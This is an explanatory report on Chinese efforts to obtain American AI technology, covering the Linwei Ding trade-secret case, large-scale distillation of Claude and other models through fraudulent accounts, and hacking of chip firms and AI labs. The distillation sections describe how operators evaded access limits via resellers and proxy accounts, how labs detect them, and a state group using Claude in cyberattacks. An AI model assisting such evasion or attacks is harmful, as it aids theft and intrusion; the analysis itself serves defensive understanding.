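On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to the incubator under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which does not require a conviction. The department said that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. According to The Wire China, Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 trade-secret documents by the end of July 2022, so at most 50 of the original uploads fall within the period the department cited.

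MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment alleges that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of his company in exchange for capital. Both could be true if the incubator never paid, which is possible because the scheme collapsed less than six weeks later. Prosecutors had argued that Ding deceived MiraclePlus with his fake reference, which makes the firm an odd target for sanctions, though its managers could read on his slides that he planned to replicate Google's platform.

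China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets and threatened unspecified measures in response, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft. The standard for overturning this kind of acquittal tends to favor the prosecution, though The Next Web describes it as demanding, because appeals judges must read the evidence in the light most favorable to the jury's verdict. If they side with the government, they can restore that verdict without a new trial.

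### Whether Chinese intelligence was involved

There is no public evidence that the Ministry of State Security or any other Chinese intelligence service recruited Ding, directed him or received his files, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the trade secrets to anyone. This makes a link to Chinese intelligence somewhat less likely, because the FBI had his devices, personal accounts and messages with business partners, and such a link would have helped prosecutors prove a benefit to the Chinese government. But the U.S. government might have kept an intercepted message out of court.

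Ding's behavior also points to private ambition. He found Rongshu through a commercial recruiter after a series of rejections, forged his own reference, and advertised his Google experience on a stage in Beijing. An agent with a handler would have had little reason to do any of this. Ding told the FBI that he took the notes only for his career. A suspect would probably say that whether or not it was true, but it is consistent with his messages. The jury never heard the statement because agents had not read him his rights.

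The Chinese government could still have obtained the files without planning the theft. Ding was in China for much of December 2023, the month he downloaded them to his own computer, and officers there could have used the counterespionage law to inspect his company's equipment. No public evidence indicates that they did.

The case is stronger evidence that a Chinese intelligence service could steal documents from Google than that one did. If the defense was right that 160,000 people could open many of these documents, a service that wanted them would need to recruit only one of those people. Ding took more than a thousand documents with a laptop and a note-taking app, and Google caught him only because of a late batch of careless uploads and a public presentation. Someone who copied at the same pace and kept quiet afterwards might have left Google without anyone checking the old logs. The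 FBI seems to have learned of the theft only when Google reported it, and Google had relied on a stranger's tip.

### Other insider cases

A charge of stealing trade secrets, which does not require proof that the defendant meant to help China, can bring a longer sentence than Ding's. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who designed sensor chips at a Los Angeles-area company, transferred more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting missile launches. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months, nearly four times Ding's term, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

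The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The crime in a conspiracy is the agreement, so prosecutors can rely on what the participants planned together and do not have to prove what a thief intended on the day he copied each file. Ding's indictment contained no conspiracy charge.

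U.S. prosecutors can fail to convict even a company that the Chinese state owns. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old economic espionage case against the state-owned Pangang Group in a way that bars prosecutors from bringing the same charges again. The case concerned industrial chemistry, and Pangang's ownership showed a much clearer link to the Chinese government than anything in Ding's messages did.

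## Distillation campaigns and what AI models reveal

Ding needed a job at Google to copy its documents, but anyone with an account can get answers from a commercial AI model. A rival developer can improve its own model by training it on those answers, a technique called distillation. In 2026 American companies, and then the US government, accused Chinese labs of doing this on a huge scale through false accounts.

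### How distillation works

A developer sends a strong model, the "teacher", thousands or millions of tasks and keeps the best answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the "student", until the student tends to give similar answers. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples.

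Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can't easily stop rivals from distilling their models too, because every answer they sell is also a possible training example. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this in their terms of use, with some exceptions, and companies can also refuse certain customers. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its model Claude in China. But resellers give Chinese customers access through accounts in other countries, and a lab can't tell who is asking from a single question about data analysis.

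### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the first detailed public count of such activity. It accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1%. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

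In April the White House repeated the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports. He cited government "information" but released none of it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was due in Beijing the next month. According to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". The State Department then sent a cable naming the same three labs as Anthropic had. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* describes the cable as a global warning.

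Anthropic's next report, on 10 September, gave much larger numbers and named seven Chinese labs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) give its figures for most of those labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
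| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named again |

Some of the growth probably comes from Anthropic searching more thoroughly. It had earlier told two senators in a letter that Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The September figure of 151 million covers May to July. Traffic peaked at just under three million exchanges a day, so July can account for at most 93 million, leaving at least 58 million for May and June. That is twice the total in the letter. Either Anthropic found more traffic when it went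 back through its records, or the count in the letter stopped early in June.

### How a company names the lab behind an account

Anthropic first has to work out which accounts have the same operator. Accounts probably do if they share a payment method, send requests with the same timing and ask variations of the same question. Anthropic then has to judge what the requests are for. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but when tens of thousands of near-identical requests arrive from hundreds of accounts, someone is probably collecting training data.

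Connecting the operator to a particular lab takes other evidence, such as network addresses and the technical data attached to each request. Anthropic says it used this data to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that the data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the lab's public product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. The match with individual employees is the strongest of these links if Anthropic read the data correctly. Timing alone would prove little, because many labs release models in the same months.

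The method has weak points. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people were involved. Server logs also record what someone asked but not what they did with the answer. For example, an engineer at a Chinese lab who uses Claude to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't distilling the model.

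Anthropic published a description of its evidence and one approximate example of a prompt, although it wrote that it was publishing its account to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter. It shared technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, who can check the claim much better than the public can. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these labs and used the same post to argue for export controls.

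### The joint advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organizations defend their networks, endorsed the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

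Much of the advisory is practical. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies tell companies to look for accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. They also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers or switching them to a weaker model without telling them.

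The agencies list the American models each Chinese firm used and the skills it was after. They do not publish account records, addresses or payment data to support these attributions, or explain how much of the information came from American companies and how much from their own collection. Some details hint at more than one source. The agencies name StepFun, which is not among the seven labs in Anthropic's September report. They also describe how Chinese firms test answers for signs of tampering, which an American company would have trouble seeing in its logs. The agencies may have learned this from an intercepted message or a human source, or a company may have inferred it.

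The entry for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, which it first released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 through 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions and got the end date wrong. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs a false account to use it. These slips don't undermine the main accusation, but they are among the few details that a reader can check.

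The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That is a fair criticism of the headlines about the figure, but DeepSeek warned in its paper that the sum covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, including work on data.

The agencies say the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. In formal American intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. Beijing knew of the allegations by July 2026, when US Commerce Department officials raised them with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to Khaleej Times. Chinese developers have since asked their industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection. The advisory contains no evidence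 on whether officials knew of the campaigns in late 2024, when the agencies say they began. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but they do not tell companies to distill American models.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, it also said that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, and objected to "overly broad geographic restrictions"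 in the American companies' user agreements.

Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and is not in itself illegal. But the ministry's reply mostly defends the technique, while the American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use. A lab that publishes its weights invites others to learn from them in a way that Anthropic does not. The ministry comes closest to addressing the accounts when it calls the restrictions they evaded unfair, but that does not deny that anyone evaded them. Moonshot did make a specific denial, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's design.

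### What each side learned

Chinese labs learned how American models answer and, in some cases, how they reason. They did not get the weights, the training methods or any unreleased systems.

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 151 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little for pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses most of the data and gives a model its general abilities. But the answers could matter a great deal in post-training, which sharpens particular skills such as coding and needs far fewer examples. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution draws the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) ("SI", for superintelligence, is the broadcaster's term for AI).

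Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The best evidence for the American view may be a delay at Zhipu. Its next large model, GLM-5.5, has fallen behind schedule partly because American companies tightened their defenses against distillation, according to one unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Those defenses would not have slowed a lab that hardly used American models' answers. But three days before that story appeared, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones thanks to a new design.

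American companies also learned what Chinese labs were working on from the millions of questions the labs sent to American models. DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic concluded that the lab was probably training its own model to steer away from such topics. Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older model when the defenses proved too strong. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the lab had released the model it was training, a view of a foreign lab's unfinished work that few intelligence services get. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

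DeepSeek and Moonshot exposed their customers' data as well as their own plans. Anthropic says that both secretly passed some of their customers' live requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days, mostly through accounts in Singapore and Japan. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information, and all of them ended up on the servers of an American company, which a US court could order to hand them over.

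Chinese labs get no such view of Americans who use their models. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, a developer in California can download them, run them on a private machine and distill from them without the lab seeing any of the questions. The ministry had to cite American research reports to show that American companies do this. Washington will also see less if the new defenses work, because a lab that can't get into Claude leaves no traces there.

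### What the labs publish

Many leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, release the weights of their main models, often with a long technical paper. An American agency can download a model on the day it comes out, count its parameters, run any test it likes and repeat the test a year later on the same file. The papers explain design choices and sometimes name the hardware. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market. The papers rarely include the training data, so outsiders can't tell from them how much of it came from an American model. Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its largest Qwen models.

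American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights. With a major release they publish a system card, which reports how the model did in tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and whether it deceived users when it had the chance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their weights. Chinese analysts can read all of this for free, but system cards seldom give a model's size, the number of chips or the amount of computing used to train it.

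The analyst can also test the released model, but the result is less certain than a test on downloaded weights. The company can change the model at any time, and if it follows the agencies' advice, it may secretly give worse answers to a tester it suspects of distillation. A Chinese lab that received such answers might unknowingly underestimate the model.

### What stays inside

Public models show where a lab stood some months ago. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so an outsider who relies on its releases can be half a year behind. American labs keep their strongest models internal, sometimes for a long time, and outsiders may learn that one exists only when the company announces a result. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said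 it would not release anything that capable for months. Chinese analysts learned that the ability existed but had no model to test or distill.

The California law requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are not public. China's labs may well report to their regulators on unreleased models too, but no comparable reporting is visible from Washington.

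Neither country's documents give total computing power. DeepSeek's paper reports the 2,048 chips used in one training run, not how many the company owns or rents, so it doesn't help check the American claim that DeepSeek later used banned Blackwell chips. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, so even a complete list of data centers in China would miss much of what it uses.

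Outsiders rely on human sources to learn about the labs' plans. Unnamed people told Reuters that GLM-5.5 was meant to come out in November 2026 with roughly three trillion parameters, and that Kimi K4 may slip to the middle of 2027. One of them said Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Whether it does depends partly on which foreign data centers get American licenses. VOA reports that BIS will decide case by case.

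## Chinese hacking of chip firms and AI companies

A lab's released models and papers don't reveal its source code, its plans, or what its unreleased systems can do. A foreign intelligence service that wants that information has to recruit someone or break into the lab's network. Security firms and journalists have documented Chinese hackers who spent years inside chip companies' networks. Much less is public about the hacking of AI companies, and there is no public confirmation that China has stolen the weights of a leading model.

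Beijing has made AI chips a priority for its spies. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, created a team to help Chinese companies get around the chip controls and to collect intelligence on the chip sector and its supply chains. Their sources, current and former officials outside China who spoke anonymously, said the campaign had begun at least two years earlier. Nobody has publicly tied a specific hack to this team.

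### Chip firms

The best-documented intruders are a group security researchers call Chimera. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security firm, described the group in 2020 after investigating break-ins at chip companies around Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry. It counted at least seven unnamed victims over about two years and said the hackers wanted chip designs, source code and development software. CyCraft placed the hackers in mainland China based on their tools, language and schedule. They mostly worked from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, and took Chinese holidays off. These clues are decent evidence of where the hackers lived but weaker evidence of who paid them, and a careful impostor could copy a work schedule.

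In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera had also been inside the systems of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 until spring 2020. The hackers logged in to employees' accounts with details leaked from other services, such as LinkedIn and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems*. They also read employees' communications, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), which lists China as the suspected sponsor. Innovation Origins repeats the figure of seven Taiwanese victims.

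Hackers got into the reservation systems of Transavia, a subsidiary of KLM, in September 2019, and the discovery of that hack led to the discovery of the one at NXP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. NXP confirmed that the hackers took intellectual property but said they did no material damage. It did not notify the public at the time, as SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports, so outsiders learned of the break-in about six years after it began. The case shows how long Chinese hackers could stay inside a chip designer, but they probably learned little about AI processors from it, because NXP mostly makes chips for cars, industrial equipment and payment cards.

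More recent campaigns against Taiwan's chip industry have come to light much faster. *Phish and Chips*, a July 2025 study by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes three groups that sent deceptive emails between March and June of that year. One posed as a job-seeking graduate student and used hijacked Taiwanese university accounts to email recruiters at chip manufacturing, packaging and testing firms. Another sent fake security warnings to staff at a chip company to steal their passwords.

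The remaining group wrote to investment analysts at several large banks, pretending to be a financial firm that wanted to work with them. The analysts all specialized in Taiwan's technology companies. They were a clever choice of target because they may hold estimates of orders and factory capacity for many companies, and may be easier to fool than TSMC's security staff.

Proofpoint's summary calls all three groups state-sponsored, but its grounds for blaming China differ between them. The fake student used a hacking program that Proofpoint had previously seen only from a well-known Chinese state group, though other habits differed enough for the company to track the two separately. The group that wrote to analysts used a server with a security certificate that had earlier appeared alongside Chinese state malware, but Proofpoint could not tell whether this meant shared software or just a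 shared supplier. The company did not explain why it attributed the password thieves to China.

Proofpoint does not report that any of these groups stole anything. An email security company can see an attack arrive, but often can't see what happens later inside the victim's network. Proofpoint had seen only sporadic attempts on the chip industry before March 2025, but that doesn't prove that Chinese spying increased. It says many established Chinese groups had stopped relying on email and were breaking in through internet-facing devices, which it is less likely to notice.

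### AI companies

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board but not the FBI or the public, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. No one has publicly attributed the breach to China or any other state, but it is sometimes cited as a Chinese operation, probably because the newspaper reported it alongside employees' fears that China could do the same.

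OpenAI did blame a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, for a later attempt. In October 2024 it said the group had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent emails with a malicious attachment to employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI said its defenses stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. Proofpoint had described what appears to be the same campaign in May, with fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. The malware was a version of a program that Chinese-speaking hackers have used for years, but its source code has long been public, so it's weak evidence of who sent the emails. OpenAI also found the group using ChatGPT for research, which may have given the company better evidence than the emails did.

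The most quoted statistic comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026), which attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China. TechInformed notes that this sector includes computer hardware, IT services, chips and software, so the figure is not a count of attacks on AI labs. The percentage also depends on which operations are counted. The same study attributes 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector to a single North Korean group, whose members take remote jobs under false identities to earn money. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must be based on different counts.

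CrowdStrike infers from Beijing's priorities that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China. It headlined its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but its published summary names no AI lab that Chinese hackers broke into and no AI technology they took.

Google has more specific evidence, though it concerns universities and research institutes. In a September 2026 report, it described a Chinese state group, UNC6508, that targets AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the hackers had access to one medical research university from September 2023 to November 2025. They took login details and communications. Google attributes the activity to the group with high confidence, according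 to Paganini's *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks* (2026), but a Google engineer told CyberScoop that the company did not know the campaign's full extent. The hackers were also interested in drones, cyber warfare and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Star's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026).

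Google's September report also covers extortionists who stole AI models and source code. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes two cases. In one, attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organization and threatened to publish them unless it paid. In the other, they took source code and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Google did not attribute either theft to China. The thefts show that hackers do steal AI models, but a healthcare organization does not hold anything comparable to the weights of GPT or Claude.

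| Target | Access before discovery | Known losses | Blamed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese chip firms, around 2018–2019 | Not published for each firm | Designs and source code sought | Hackers in mainland China |
| NXP, 2017–2020 | More than two years | Intellectual property, including chip designs | Chinese group |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not published | Details from a staff forum | Private individual |
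| OpenAI staff, 2024 | None at work addresses | None reported | Suspected China-based group |
| Taiwan's chip sector, 2025 | Not published | None reported | Three Chinese state-sponsored groups |
| Medical research university, 2023–2025 | 26 months | Login details and communications | Chinese state group |

Hackers spent more than two years inside the networks of NXP and the university, the two victims with published dates and confirmed losses. The campaigns that defenders caught early have no reported losses. A company that has found no intruder therefore can't be very sure it has none.

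### Whether China has stolen a model's weights

No one has publicly established that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), and no indictment, official statement or security firm's report identifies such a theft. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models" or AI products by advanced hacking groups, which normally means state-backed ones. Google sees attacks on its own systems and on the customers it helps, so other labs may have been attacked without its knowledge.

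Chinese hackers may still be able to steal the labs' model weights. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level security scale, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Under the scale, which RAND researchers published in 2024, a company at level three should be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company at level four should also be able to stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and one at level five their top-priority operations. A lab at level three therefore probably could not stop a serious attempt by a Chinese intelligence service.

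The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic said that RAND had no access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). But it also told the newspaper that defending against state-backed hackers needed more investment, and it had acknowledged gaps in its defenses against them in an August risk report, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection. The ratings and the companies' responses concern how hard a theft would be, and neither company has said that one happened.

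Model weights are easier to guard than documents because the files are so large. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to copy over a 100-megabit connection. A lab that limits outgoing traffic, as Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do, has a chance of catching this, but it would hardly notice a transfer as small as the thousand documents that Linwei Ding took from Google. So hackers who broke into a lab are more likely to have stolen its research notes than its models, even though the models are more valuable.

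Stolen data may be useful even if the thief cannot read it yet. The NSA warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. ProtoThema mentions the concern that intelligence services are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. An intercepted file could then reveal a lab's secrets years after it was sent, without any break-in for the lab to detect.

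### Gladstone AI's claim that the labs are penetrated

*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, says the leading AI labs are almost certainly penetrated, with China as the main concern. It argues that the United States should secure its labs and data centers before starting any national project to build superintelligence. The Harrises founded Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government on AI risks.

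The study relied heavily on interviews with AI researchers, data center operators and people with intelligence or special forces backgrounds. TIME, which saw the study before publication, described two incidents from the interviews. In one, attackers targeted a top American technology company's AI data center and stole intellectual property. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose loss would have shut down a similar site for months. The public version names neither the companies nor the attackers, so readers cannot check the incidents or tell whether China was responsible. OpenAI told TIME that the study's claims about its security appeared outdated.

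The rest of the case is an inference that someone has probably broken in, because the labs hold extremely valuable secrets, Chinese services are good at hacking, and the labs' defenses are weak. Past breaches support this. Google said in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the email of senior American officials. US officials now suspect that hackers tied to China have entered sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times. If they can get into those networks, a young company that hires quickly and wants its researchers to share ideas would seem an easier target.

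The Harrises are probably right if "penetrated" means that a Chinese service has at some time read an employee's email or has a source on the staff of one of these companies, since it would be surprising if years of effort had produced nothing. But the public evidence is far too weak to support "almost certainly" if the word means that China can regularly copy weights or read the labs' research as it happens.

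Chinese labs' behavior is some evidence against the stronger reading. In the summer of 2026 they were still sending American models well over a hundred million requests through false accounts, which would make little sense if they already had the weights. The MSS could have a stolen model and not share it with them, since a company that released something built on it might expose the theft. But then the theft would have done little of what the American government mostly fears, which is helping China's AI industry.

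The labs could settle part of the argument by letting outside investigators search their networks and publish their findings. But they have security reasons not to. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic limits what it says about its defenses to avoid helping attackers.

### Chinese-made equipment in American data centers

The Harrises also warned that many critical parts of a modern data center come mostly or only from China, and that some attacks costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. An equipment maker can build a way into a machine before the customer turns it on, and may have a legitimate reason to connect to it later for maintenance. The maker could use that access for supply-chain intelligence or for sabotage.

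In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart equipment connected to power grids had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current. Over the previous nine months, the experts had also found undocumented cellular radios in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall. Reuters' two sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had examined. In September Reuters reported a similar warning from the US Federal Highway Administration about inverters and battery systems that power road signs and traffic cameras.

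Neither report says that anyone used a radio to spy or cause damage, and neither concerns a data center. A manufacturer might fit one communications module to every model and forget to list it in the manual for some of them. The US Energy Department said undisclosed functions might not be malicious, but buyers needed to know about them. The experts haven't published their teardowns, so other laboratories can't check them as they could the TSMC die in Huawei's processors.

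There is better evidence that a Chinese company can switch off equipment remotely. In November 2024, some inverters in the United States stopped working after a command from China. Reuters reported that the incident led to a commercial dispute between Sol-Ark, an American distributor, and Deye, its Chinese supplier, but did not report that a government was behind the shutdown.

In 2019 the US government became suspicious of a large Chinese-made transformer that a federal power agency had ordered for a substation in Colorado, and took it to Sandia National Laboratories for examination. The government has not published Sandia's findings, which could mean that the transformer was harmless or that the findings are secret.

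Chinese companies also supply network parts. Innolight, based in Suzhou, is one of the world's largest makers of optical transceivers, the plugs that turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fiber. AI data centers use very large numbers of them. In October 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that Innolight and a competitor, Eoptolink, should be on its list of companies that help China's military. That is a judgment about the companies' ties and does not mean that anyone found a hidden function in their products.

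What a hidden connection could reveal depends on where it is. A compromised power system could report how much electricity a data center uses from minute to minute, which would show the start of a big training run much better than a satellite can. It couldn't read the weights, which pass through servers and network cables. A transceiver handles that data, but a tampered one would have to send it out past the site's defenses, which would be difficult because of the volume of data. Chinese-made equipment is therefore a more plausible way to monitor or disable a data center than to steal a model.

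American agencies said in February 2024 that the Chinese hacking group they call Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure operators, including energy companies, for at least five years. The hackers hid their traffic behind old routers made by Cisco and Netgear, both American companies. The Chinese intrusions that American agencies have documented did not need Chinese equipment, so replacing Chinese parts would remove one possible way in but would not prevent intrusions like these.

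### What buyers disclose to get rare earths

Beijing can also ask foreign companies for information through export licensing. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. China refines nearly all of the world's supply of several of these metals. Chipmakers use one of them, yttrium, to coat the inside of etching machines, and the precise motors in chipmaking tools contain rare-earth magnets.

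The Chinese exporter applies for the license, but the foreign buyer must supply information about who will use the material and for what. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was asking for production details and confidential customer lists, and some companies said they had to supply photographs. Elon Musk had said in April that China wanted assurances that Tesla would not use the magnets in its humanoid robots for military purposes. In October 2025 the ministry announced that it would review requests case by case if the material was for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. It suspended those rules a month later, after a truce with Washington, but the April licensing system stayed in place.

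Companies hand over this information themselves, so the access is certain. An official who reads applications from several makers of chip equipment could estimate how many machines they plan to build and see who their customers are. The information would be current, and a buyer that lied would risk losing its supply. But it covers only companies that need these materials, and the official would learn nothing from it about an AI lab's models.

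There is no public evidence that the commerce ministry passes applications to the MSS, though China's intelligence law would require it to cooperate if asked. Beijing says its controls follow international practice, which is partly true, since BIS also asks about the end user when it reviews an application. But customer lists and factory photographs go beyond what an exporter might expect to give, particularly when the officials reading them also promote Chinese competitors.

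### China's denials

China denies the hacking accusations in general terms. In November 2025 Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including large technology firms, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and said China cracks down on all forms of cyberattack, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. He did not respond to specific details, though Anthropic had published few of them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, asked how the company had identified the attackers as Chinese-backed.

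Evidence of that kind may become scarcer. Anthropic could watch the hackers because they were using its service. Google now suspects that UNC6508 runs AI models inside the cloud systems it has broken into, which lets it use the victims' computing power with less outside monitoring (Ticong 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

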